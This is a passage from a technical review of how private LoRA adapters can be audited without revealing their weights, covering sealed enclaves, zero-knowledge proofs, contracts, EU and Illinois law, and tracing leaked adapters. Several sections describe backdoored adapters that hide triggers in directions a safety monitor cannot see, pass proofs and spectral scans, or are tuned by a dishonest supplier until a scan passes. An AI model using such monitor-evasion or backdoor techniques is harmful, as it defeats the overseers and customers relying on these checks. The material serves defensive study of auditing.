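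Keeping the inspector's coefficients secret from the owner carries a small risk for the owner. For example, an inspector could load coefficients for estimating the size of the training set and infer something about that size from the pass or fail result. The inspector would learn only one bit per scan, but the owner would not know what that bit revealed. The two sides could ask a third party to check the coefficients.

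The owner does not have to hand over the adapter after a failed scan. The owner and inspector could agree in advance that, after any warning, the enclave will load the public base model and run a behavioural test. The inspector would then receive the combined result of both tests, though a detailed report with sample answers would reveal more.

### Returning a repaired file to the owner alone

An enclave can also modify a model and return it without showing it to the inspector. Schnabl and colleagues include a step for compressing a model that is too large for the audit enclave. The owner and the enclave share a secret key. The enclave decrypts the model, compresses it, encrypts the new version with the shared key and sends it back. It also publishes a signed statement with the hashes of both versions, so that others can accept one as the compressed form of the other.

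Replacing the compression program with a repair program would give a procedure for adapters:

1. The owner encrypts the adapter to the enclave, as for a scan.
2. The enclave runs the agreed repair and produces a new adapter, M′.
3. It scans M′ and releases the pass or fail.
4. It encrypts M′ with k and sends it to the owner.
5. It publishes a signed statement containing H(M), H(M′), the hash of the repair program and the scan result.

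The inspector sees neither version and so cannot compare them, although a customer who already has the original and later receives M′ still can.

Repairing an adapter inside the enclave is an untested extension of the protocol. CSULoRA, subspace projection and LoRAShield would suit it well because they run automatically on a few simple inputs. For LoRAShield, the owner could encrypt the name of the unwanted concept along with the adapter. A repair that requires an expert to examine the weights and try different edits would not work, because the expert would have to see inside the enclave.

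The signed statement shows which program changed the adapter, but not whether the change improved it, so the owner should still test M′ before replacing the original.

If the supplier keeps M′ and sells access to it, the customer can check the hash through the enclave that serves the model. If the customer receives the file, it can calculate the hash itself, but the owner then depends on a confidentiality agreement. In both cases the hash identifies one exact file, so adding BA to the base model's weights or storing the weights at lower precision changes the hash. An enclave has to perform and sign those steps too, or the customer cannot connect the deployed model to the one that passed the scan.

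## Proving a property without showing the weights

An owner can also keep the adapter on its own computer and send the inspector a mathematical proof about it. The inspector checks the proof without receiving the file, and neither side has to trust a chip maker. Before making the proof, the owner has to commit to the specific file it covers.

### Committing to an adapter and proving one equation

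A commitment is a short value that ties its owner to one file without revealing it. The owner can make one by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the file and publishing the hash of the two together. The owner can't swap the file afterwards, because finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. The salt prevents anyone who obtains a copy of the adapter from confirming that it matches the commitment, which they could do with the plain hash in an enclave's signed statement.

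A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the committed file is true and reveals nothing else about the file. Suppose one of an adapter's two matrices, A, is the single row (2, 3, 2), and the owner wants to prove that its first and third numbers are equal. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so counting starts again at 0 after 100.

1. The owner chooses a random row whose first and third numbers are also equal, such as m = (40, 77, 40), and commits to both A and m.
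2. The inspector picks a random number e from 0 to 100, such as 10.
3. The owner sends z = m + eA, which is (60, 6, 60), and the same combination of the two salts.
4. The inspector checks that the first and third numbers of z are equal and that z matches the commitments.

Step 4 needs commitments that anyone can combine, so that the inspector can calculate the commitment to m + eA from the commitments to m and A. Some types of commitment allow this, but a plain hash does not.

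The inspector learns nothing about A beyond the equation, because m is random and every z with equal first and third numbers is equally likely. An owner who had committed to (2, 3, 5) would almost certainly fail. The difference between the first and third numbers of z would be

$$z_1 - z_3 = (m_1 - m_3) - 3e,$$

which is zero for only one of the 101 possible values of e, and the owner has to commit to m before learning e. Real systems use much larger ranges, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. The owner can also calculate e by hashing the commitments, so that anyone can check the proof later without taking part.

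The row (2, 3, 103) would also pass, though it shouldn't, because 103 equals 2 modulo 101. A real proof also has to show that every number is small enough not to wrap around.

### An adapter that reads only what a monitor watches

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) uses a proof of this kind to rule out one type of hidden channel in an adapter. In the paper's setting, a company runs a safety monitor alongside its model. The monitor multiplies a layer's input x by a public matrix M and checks the result for signs of trouble. It cannot detect any input pattern for which Mx = 0, however it processes Mx afterwards, so an adapter could react to such a pattern undetected.

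Dahlem and Vieira don't try to detect this in finished adapters, because honest ones use the invisible patterns too. On GPT-2, the monitor they study misses 640 of 768 directions, and an honestly trained adapter had 88% of its value update there, compared with 91% for a random one. Instead, the owner builds the adapter so that

$$A = CM$$

for some secret matrix C. The update then adds BAx = BCMx to the layer's output, which is zero whenever Mx is zero, whatever B contains.

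Take a monitor that watches two quantities, the sum of the first and third inputs and the second input alone:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=CM=\begin{pmatrix}2&3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The monitor cannot detect x = (1, 0, −1) because the first and third inputs cancel. They also cancel in A, since 2 − 2 = 0. An adapter with the row (2, 3, 5) would give 2 − 5 = −3, so x could serve as a secret trigger for it. No choice of C produces that row, because the first and third numbers in each row of CM are always equal. For this monitor, proving A = CM therefore means proving the equation in the earlier example.

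ServeGuard checks the larger equation by multiplying both sides by random vectors r:

$$(A - CM)\,r = 0.$$

If A = CM, the result is zero for every r. For the row (2, 3, 5) and the C above, the difference is (0, 0, 3), so any r with a nonzero third entry gives a nonzero result. The proof uses ten vectors, each derived from a hash of the commitment, with entries drawn from about 8,000 values. A given false equation passes all ten with probability about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The inspector calculates Mr from the public base model, so the owner cannot substitute an easier monitor. The proof also includes checks that no number wraps around.

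### What the proof costs

Dahlem and Vieira measured the cost on adapters for GPT-2's value matrices:

| Coverage | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, equation only | 6.4 s | 96 ms | 5.5 KB |
| One layer, with a salted commitment | 48 s | 347 ms | 6.0 KB |
| All 12 layers, with salted commitments | 555 s | 4.1 s | 70 KB |

An owner would need the slower version, because the commitment ties the proof to a particular adapter. ServeGuard's commitment is a salted hash, so the owner has to prove that hashing the hidden A, C and salt gives the published value, which takes most of the 48 seconds. The owner does this once per release, and the finished adapter runs as fast as any other.

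Adapters built this way lost little quality. On a half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, adapters that could read only a quarter of the directions kept 98% to 99% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. This held for two sets of general instructions but has not yet been shown for larger models or more specialised tasks. An existing adapter would normally fail the test, so its owner would have to retrain it or remove the parts that read invisible patterns.

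The choice of monitor matters far more for security than for quality. Adapters built for a randomly chosen monitor performed just as well in quality, but the base model reacted at 89% of full strength to patterns that monitor missed. ServeGuard's proof covers only what the adapter adds, so the base model's reactions to those patterns remain.

The main monitor in the study starts with the query and key matrices of one attention head, which determine which tokens the head attends to, and adds directions that strongly affect the value matrix's output. On Llama-3.2-3B, the query and key matrices cover 256 of 3,072 directions. The value matrix has 1,024 outputs, so adding 1,024 well-chosen directions covers everything that affects them.

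### What stays exposed and unproved

ServeGuard hides A but publishes B. For a rank-16 adapter on the value matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, B holds 16,384 of the adapter's 65,536 numbers. Every output pattern the update can add is a combination of B's columns. In Africa and colleagues' experiments, the strongest output direction was enough to identify the subject of an image adapter. B alone doesn't show which combination is strongest, but an owner should assume B reveals something about the training data. Dahlem and Vieira acknowledge that an owner who wants to hide the whole update needs a different design.

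The customer deploying the adapter receives the whole file, along with C and the salt. It needs them because the proof covers only the adapter behind the commitment, and the supplier could deliver a different one. Before loading the file, the customer's software recalculates the commitment and checks that A = CM exactly. ServeGuard can therefore hide A from a regulator, a model hub or an outside inspector, but it does not hide anything from the customer.

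The proof also covers only value matrices, so it would miss a backdoor in the query, key, output or MLP matrices. The MLP matrices mattered most in the study of prompt-injection detectors described earlier.

Even in the value matrices, a backdoor can use patterns that M does capture. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that passes both the proof and the loading check but changes the model's output seven times as much on a trigger prompt as on other prompts. The monitor receives enough information to detect this, but someone still has to program it to recognise the trigger.

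The exclusion is still useful against an attacker who wants to evade a known monitor. The check rejected an adapter based on SteerEdit, a published attack whose trigger lay mostly in the invisible directions. A version of the attack changed enough to pass the check was roughly twice as visible to the monitor.

### Trying a private adapter before buying it

*ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) addresses a different problem. A customer wants to know whether an adapter works with its base model before the supplier hands over the file. The customer runs the public base model and, at each adapted matrix, sends the input x to the supplier, which returns BAx. The customer adds this to the base model's result and continues to the next layer. Afterwards, the supplier proves that each answer came from its hidden matrices, A and B.

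For an adapter with 32 pairs of matrices on Llama 3.1 8B, setting up and generating each proof took an average of 105 seconds, or about 56 minutes for all 32 done one at a time. The customer can verify each proof in one or two seconds. These tests used three texts of five tokens each, which is far too little to judge an adapter's quality. The proofs establish only that the supplier did the multiplication correctly, so the customer has to judge quality from the model's replies.

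The proofs hide both B and A, but the answers can reveal their product. The customer chooses x and sees BAx, and the protocol does not prove that x came from a real text. A customer could send an input that is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere and receive one column of BA. Repeating this for all 3,072 positions would recover the whole update to a query matrix of Llama-3.2-3B. For a rank-16 update, 16 varied inputs would normally reveal the range of output patterns. The supplier should therefore strictly limit the number of inputs, although Roy and colleagues do not discuss this.

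They also acknowledge that the customer does not yet commit to the inputs it sends, so the proofs don't cover the whole path from prompt to reply. Their protocol has no step in which the supplier commits to the file it will deliver after payment. *VeriLoRA* (2025) instead proves that a supplier carried out LoRA fine-tuning correctly, while hiding the weights and the training data.

### Proving the result of an agreed audit

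Proofs can cover broader questions about a private model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presented an early general system, ZKAUDIT. The owner commits to the training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. A user then proposes a function F, and the owner publishes F(data, weights) with a proof that the result is correct.

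Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and a film recommender, which are tiny by the standards of language models. They estimated these computing costs:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate how highly the recommender ranks an item, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same estimate to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Compare 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work | $108 |
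| Train the recommender twice to see how a change affects it | $8,456 |

ZKAUDIT hides the data and weights but reveals the model's architecture and the result of F. The owner has to examine F before agreeing to it, because the system can also prove the result of a function that returns the training data. ZKAUDIT also does not protect against poisoned data. If an attacker has added backdoor examples to the training set, the owner can still prove that it trained on that set.

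*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models, without the computation needed to prove the training. The inspector chooses how to score the model, the owner commits to the weights, and the inspector then chooses the test texts. The owner therefore cannot adjust the model to suit the test and has to prove the score of the committed version. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Unlike in the Gemini pilot, the owner sees the test texts, so the inspector cannot count on them staying secret for the next test.

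A customer who buys only access to a model could ask for proof that each answer came from the committed version. Such proofs would expose a supplier that has one adapter inspected and serves another. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. However, these proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

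Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a model with 401 billion weights and produces about 19 MB of proof per request, but by default checks only one token of the reply. Each commitment can also be used for only a limited number of batches. Its successor, described in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), removes that limit by disguising every value that depends on the weights with new random numbers in each proof.

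### Whether an owner could prove the 20-number scan

An owner could also prove the result of running the spectral detector. The owner would commit to the adapter and prove that its score is below the detector's threshold, and the inspector would learn only whether the adapter passed. No published system does this, but each step has a known solution.

The singular values look difficult because computing an SVD takes many steps. Checking one is much easier. The owner calculates the SVD in the ordinary way, keeps U, Σ and V secret, and proves that

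$$BA = U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad U^{\top}U = I,\qquad V^{\top}V = I.$$

These equations need only multiplication, and random vectors can test them, as in ServeGuard. Rounding will keep the two sides from matching exactly, so the proof has to allow a small error and show that the error could not change the verdict.

Four of the five statistics follow from the singular values. The largest singular value and the norm take little extra work to prove. The owner can prove the energy share E without division by showing that E multiplied by the sum of the singular values equals the largest singular value, up to rounding. The entropy requires logarithms, which the owner can look up in a public table as part of the proof.

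Computing kurtosis requires every entry of the four updates, about 25 million numbers for Llama-3.2-3B. Proving the result with older general-purpose methods would be very slow. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) puts the time for proving a limit on the sum of 16.8 million squares at about 11 hours. Newer systems are much faster and should be able to handle 25 million entries. Solberg's longest run involved about 600 billion committed values and took 398 seconds, although an owner would need a version that hides the weights.

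Shang and colleagues also offer a shortcut that takes 19 seconds. It gives every entry of the update a random sign, adds the entries up, and proves that 40 such sums are all small. This can only show that the norm is below a limit, whereas the detector needs the norm's value. The limit may also be looser than their test suggests. With their settings, the formula gives a threshold for each sum of 4.4 times the permitted norm, so an update with 1.5 times the permitted norm should fail only about one time in eight, but they report that it failed 498 times out of 500.

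The last step is simple. The detector's probability passes the threshold τ exactly when

$$w^{\top}z + b \ge \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},$$

so the proof needs only a weighted sum and a comparison. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set τ at 0.389 for Llama, which makes the right-hand side about −0.45.

The inspector would still have to check that the proof program matches the detector. Some proof systems, including the one ServeGuard uses, also start from public numbers derived from a secret. Anyone who knows the secret could forge proofs. ZKAUDIT can use numbers that more than 75 participants generated together, which are secure if at least one participant was honest.

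### A correct scan can pass a backdoored adapter

A proof of this kind would show that the inspector's program returned "pass" when run on the committed adapter. It would not make the program better at finding backdoors, so an owner could still produce a valid proof of a clean scan for any poisoned adapter that the program misses, or for a model with the undetectable backdoors described earlier.

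Attackers who hide their changes make the problem worse. Dahlem and Vieira's own version of the spectral detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on conspicuous attacks but only 0.65 on stealthy ones. They also tested limits on the norm, rank and sparsity of an update, the properties that Shang and colleagues prove. Limits loose enough to accept a clean adapter also accepted a backdoored one of the same size and rank. Shang and colleagues recommend combining their proofs with tests of the model's behaviour.

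Such a test can also come with a proof, as in zkLLMPoT, but a correct score on the inspector's texts gives little evidence about a trigger that none of them contains. ServeGuard's guarantee is stronger in that it holds for every possible input, but it applies only to patterns that the monitor cannot detect.

Using a proof instead of an enclave can help a dishonest supplier. With the proofs described here, the supplier runs the detector and so needs its coefficients, which an enclave could have kept secret. As with a scanner at its own site, the supplier could adjust a poisoned adapter until the adapter passed, then commit to that version and send a valid proof.

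## Contracts, law and tracing a leaked adapter

An inspector who wants to study an adapter's weights and try different edits needs the file, which neither a sealed enclave nor a zero-knowledge proof provides. Once the inspector has it, the owner depends on the inspector's legal duties, which can deter misuse and give the owner a legal claim if it happens, but don't make the file harder to copy.

### When an adapter is a trade secret

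Trade-secret law protects confidential business information that nobody has to register. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act apply nearly the same test:

- **Secrecy:** people who normally deal with this kind of information do not know it and cannot easily obtain it.
- **Value:** the information is worth something commercially because it is secret.
- **Protection:** the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law firm Freshfields notes that the EU standard depends on the circumstances.

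A private adapter can meet this test even if its base model is public, because the secret is the numbers the owner added. An adapter on a public hub fails at the first step. The claim is also weak if a competitor could train an equally good adapter in two hours from public data, because secrecy then has little value. An owner who used private examples or spent months on trial and error has a stronger claim.

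Sending the adapter to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement does not end its secrecy, because the inspector has accepted a duty to protect it. The agreement is also evidence that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the adapter secret, although a court could still ask whether the owner sent the file unencrypted or let dozens of people open it.

Without an agreement, the owner can argue that the circumstances implied a duty of confidence. The inspector can reply that an owner who cared about secrecy would have asked for a promise. The inspector may also be free to study the file, since both laws permit reverse engineering. Under the directive, anyone who lawfully holds a product may examine and test it unless they have a legal duty that limits what they may learn. An inspector with no such duty could run the classifiers described earlier and keep the results.

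Even a strong trade secret claim fails against a competitor who independently trains a similar adapter. Someone who obtains a leaked copy is generally liable only if they knew or should have known where it came from. Publication ends the secrecy altogether, so after Meta's LLaMA weights leaked, promises from approved researchers could not make them secret again.

### What the agreement should fix

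An agreement that protects only "the file" leaves out much of what an inspector can learn or produce. The main terms for an adapter are:

| Subject | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The inspector may screen this adapter for named risks. It may not use the adapter to train its own detectors or collect answers to train an imitation. |
| Copies | The agreement names the machines that may hold the file and the people who may open it. The inspector logs every copy. |
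| Derived findings | Statistics, word lists, recorded activations and model answers are as confidential as the weights. The agreement states who receives the report. |
| Edited versions | The owner owns any repaired adapter. The inspector may not keep both versions, because subtracting them shows what the repair removed. |
| Deletion | The inspector deletes the file and its backups by a fixed date and confirms this in writing. |
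| Subcontractors | The owner approves each one, and the inspector answers for any breach by them. |

The purpose clause may deprive the inspector of reference adapters for its detector, since any clean submission could serve as one. A willing owner could let the inspector keep the spectral detector's 20 numbers while deleting the file.

Hurel and colleagues, whose report Google supported, recommend several of these terms for frontier models, including data destruction, access that expires and a ban on collecting outputs for imitation. They also want evaluators to report breaches and to pass a security assessment before receiving access. Subcontractors can expose information too. In one of the report's examples, a contractor working for Anthropic left a folder open to the public that listed websites for use in fine-tuning, though there was no evidence that anyone had misused it.

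If the inspector deletes the adapter and its working notes, it may lack the evidence to defend its report if a backdoor appears later. One solution is for the owner to store the originals while the inspector keeps only a hash of each. In a dispute, the owner would have to produce files that match the hashes.

A contract cannot make people forget what they learned during screening. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An owner can ask that the people who examine its adapter stay off competing projects for a time.

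Owners have few public contracts to copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers and evaluators usually negotiate their terms case by case and keep them confidential. OpenAI has published some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers.

### Regulators that can demand the weights

A regulator can get access without the owner's agreement if a statute entitles it to. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this power over general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Each request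 must state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines for refusing.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it, and every kind of access that the provider's own employees have.

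It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the provider from learning the tests but also removes a record that could help the provider trace a leak.

In return, the people who receive the information have legal duties. The Act's confidentiality rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces, already requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Under the same rule, authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. The 2026 regulation extends these limits to the independent experts. The Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them and may dismiss any who fail to keep information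 confidential.

The duty of confidence does not override the directive's protections for whistleblowers and free expression, or prevent authorities from exchanging information and issuing warnings. Authorities may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

Most adapter owners will never deal with these powers, because a small adapter for one task is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model. Article 78 would not normally cover a security firm that a customer hires privately, so the owner still needs a contract with that firm.

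### Private audits under the Illinois law

Illinois relies on private auditors under SB 315. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The annual audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

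Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must receive all materials it reasonably needs. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

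The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. For each redaction, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Any of the auditor's notes that reach the state government are exempt from public-records requests.

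The audit covers the developer's compliance with its safety framework and related duties. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, but nobody has to scan the weights for backdoors. Theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a purely commercial theft could go unreported.

### Clean teams, clean rooms and graded access

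Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to borrow two practices from company mergers. The first is a clean team, a group of people who may see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The second is a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space where the team examines that information. The auditors could also work on monitored devices or split the work so that nobody sees everything.

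These practices would suit a customer that screens a supplier's adapter itself but also trains competing adapters. Its clean team could examine the weights on the supplier's premises and tell the purchasing department only whether the adapter passed. The supplier would still have to trust the clean team, but not the customer's product developers.

The EU's 2026 regulation uses a similar arrangement when a company facing a fine needs to see other companies' confidential documents. The company names a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts in advance. These people may read the full documents, sometimes only at the Commission's premises, but may not pass the contents to the company. If they go to work for the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it ends, they must tell the Commission.

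Access can also increase in steps. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which Hurel and colleagues also use:

| Level | Access to the model | Accompanying information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A significant rise in capabilities |
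| AL3 | Full access to internals | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels need some adjustment for adapters. An inspector can reasonably start with outputs, which worked better than the weight page on Bulut's LoRA adapters, and request the file only if a specific test needs it. AL2 also carries risk, because token probabilities allow several of the membership inference attacks described earlier.

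Cost limits how far a small supplier can copy these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that even their most basic type of frontier audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which could easily exceed the value of an adapter. A contract, an expiring account and a short visit to the supplier's office are more realistic.

### Secrecy as a reason to refuse an inspection

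Owners have good reason to worry about theft. Hurel and colleagues report that AI companies fear reverse engineering, tampering and leaks of intellectual property, and that the lack of agreed standards makes them more cautious. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely and think companies can probably reduce the risk with safeguards used in other industries. Neither group measures how often evaluators leak, and companies have little incentive to publicise such incidents.

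Evaluators worry that a company can use confidentiality to avoid an embarrassing finding. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the AI Act favours companies, because authorities have to show that they need the information, while a company can invoke trade secrets with little evidence. Margoni and King (2026) point out that both sides can appeal to fundamental rights, since the EU Charter protects property and business freedom as well as good administration and effective legal remedies.

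The 2026 regulation addresses part of the Oxford criticism. Providers of general-purpose models must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and they face fines if they refuse access. In proceedings over a fine, the Commission may ask a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document and supply a version that others can read. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These rules do not help an evaluator who works by invitation, because the company can withdraw the invitation.

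For voluntary audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a rule from financial auditing. If a company withholds information without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, which the company should be able to challenge. It is hard to decide which reasons are adequate. An adapter owner who refuses to send the file but offers a sealed scan and full output tests is still accepting scrutiny, whereas one who rejects every option gives the customer little reason to trust the adapter.

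Spina Alì and Yu, in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, suggest borrowing from the pharmaceutical sector, where regulators also handle valuable secrets. They wrote about a draft of the AI Act, but a third party still has to assess a product without becoming a source of leaks.

### Recognising a stolen adapter by its behaviour

If an owner suspects that a competitor's service is running the owner's adapter and can obtain the competitor's file, perhaps through a court order, the comparison is fairly simple. Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, so the owner should compare the products rather than the files or their hashes. If the thief has merged the adapter into the base model, the owner can subtract the base first.

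Without the file, the owner has only the service's answers. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, tested whether answers can identify one particular adapter. Their examiner knows the public base model and can run it locally. The examiner sends the same text x to the service and the base model, then subtracts the scores:

$$r(x) = O_{\text{service}}(x) - O_{\text{base}}(x).$$

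The subtraction removes what the two models have in common and leaves the adapter's effect. The examiner summarises the size and pattern of these differences across many texts in a signature. A classifier then compares two signatures and estimates whether they come from the same adapter.

The researchers deliberately made the comparison difficult. They used BERT, an older language model from Google, and trained adapters to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the adapters had the same base model, task, rank and target matrices, and differed only in their training runs. The classifier had to match two signatures of the same adapter, made with different sets of texts, and reject pairs of signatures from separately trained adapters. The final test used only adapters that were not in the classifier's training data.

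On five held-out services, the AUROC was 0.940 (uncertainty range 0.889 to 1.000). At a threshold chosen to catch 95% of true matches, the classifier wrongly matched 10% of the pairs from different adapters. This is a strong result for such similar adapters, but five services is a very small sample.

A 10% rate of false matches also makes the test better suited to checking one suspect than to searching a whole market. If an owner checks 100 equally similar services and one of them runs the stolen adapter, the test would probably find it but would also flag about ten innocent services. Most real services would differ more from the owner's and should be easier to rule out.

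The examiner also needs more than most commercial services provide, because the matching test used the full scores for every possible answer. Yao and colleagues did not report a matching test on answers alone. In a related test, the examiner guessed the kind of adapter and its approximate rank, and accuracy fell to chance when the service returned only labels. Freely written text also gave weak results. A thief could therefore defeat this method by hiding the scores, although rounding them to two decimal places made no difference to the related test.

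The examiner must also know the base model. Yao and colleagues' check for a mismatched base performed close to chance, so an outsider could not tell whether a failed match meant a different adapter or the wrong base. The true matches in the experiment came from unaltered adapters, so it does not show whether the method would recognise an adapter that a thief had trained further.

The researchers consider the method practical when the examiner has the necessary access, such as when a platform checks the models it hosts. A platform that runs a suspect service could supply the scores and confirm the base model. An outside owner would probably need the platform's cooperation or a court order.

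### What a match can prove

A match would be evidence that two services run the same adapter, but it would not show how the second service obtained it. Its operator may have a licence, or the leak may have come from a customer rather than the inspector. The owner also needs the agreement, the access log and a dated record of the file, such as a commitment published before the inspection. A commitment shows that the owner had the adapter on that date, which helps if the operator claims to have made it first.

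Marking each copy of an adapter could help identify the source of a leak. In a rank-16 adapter, the owner can double any column of B and halve the corresponding row of A without changing their product. Doubling and halving are normally exact in computer arithmetic, so the adapter's answers stay the same. The owner can either double or leave alone each of the 16 columns, so a single weight matrix allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, distinguishable copies. The owner could send a different copy to each inspector and record who received which.

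This follows from the algebra of LoRA, but none of the studies above tested it as a way to trace leaks. A careful thief could erase the mark by factoring the product BA into a new B and A, and nobody can detect the mark just by querying the stolen adapter. If an inspector's marked copy appeared online unchanged, the owner would know whose copy it was, but not whether the inspector had leaked it or been hacked. Other people could already have downloaded the adapter by then.
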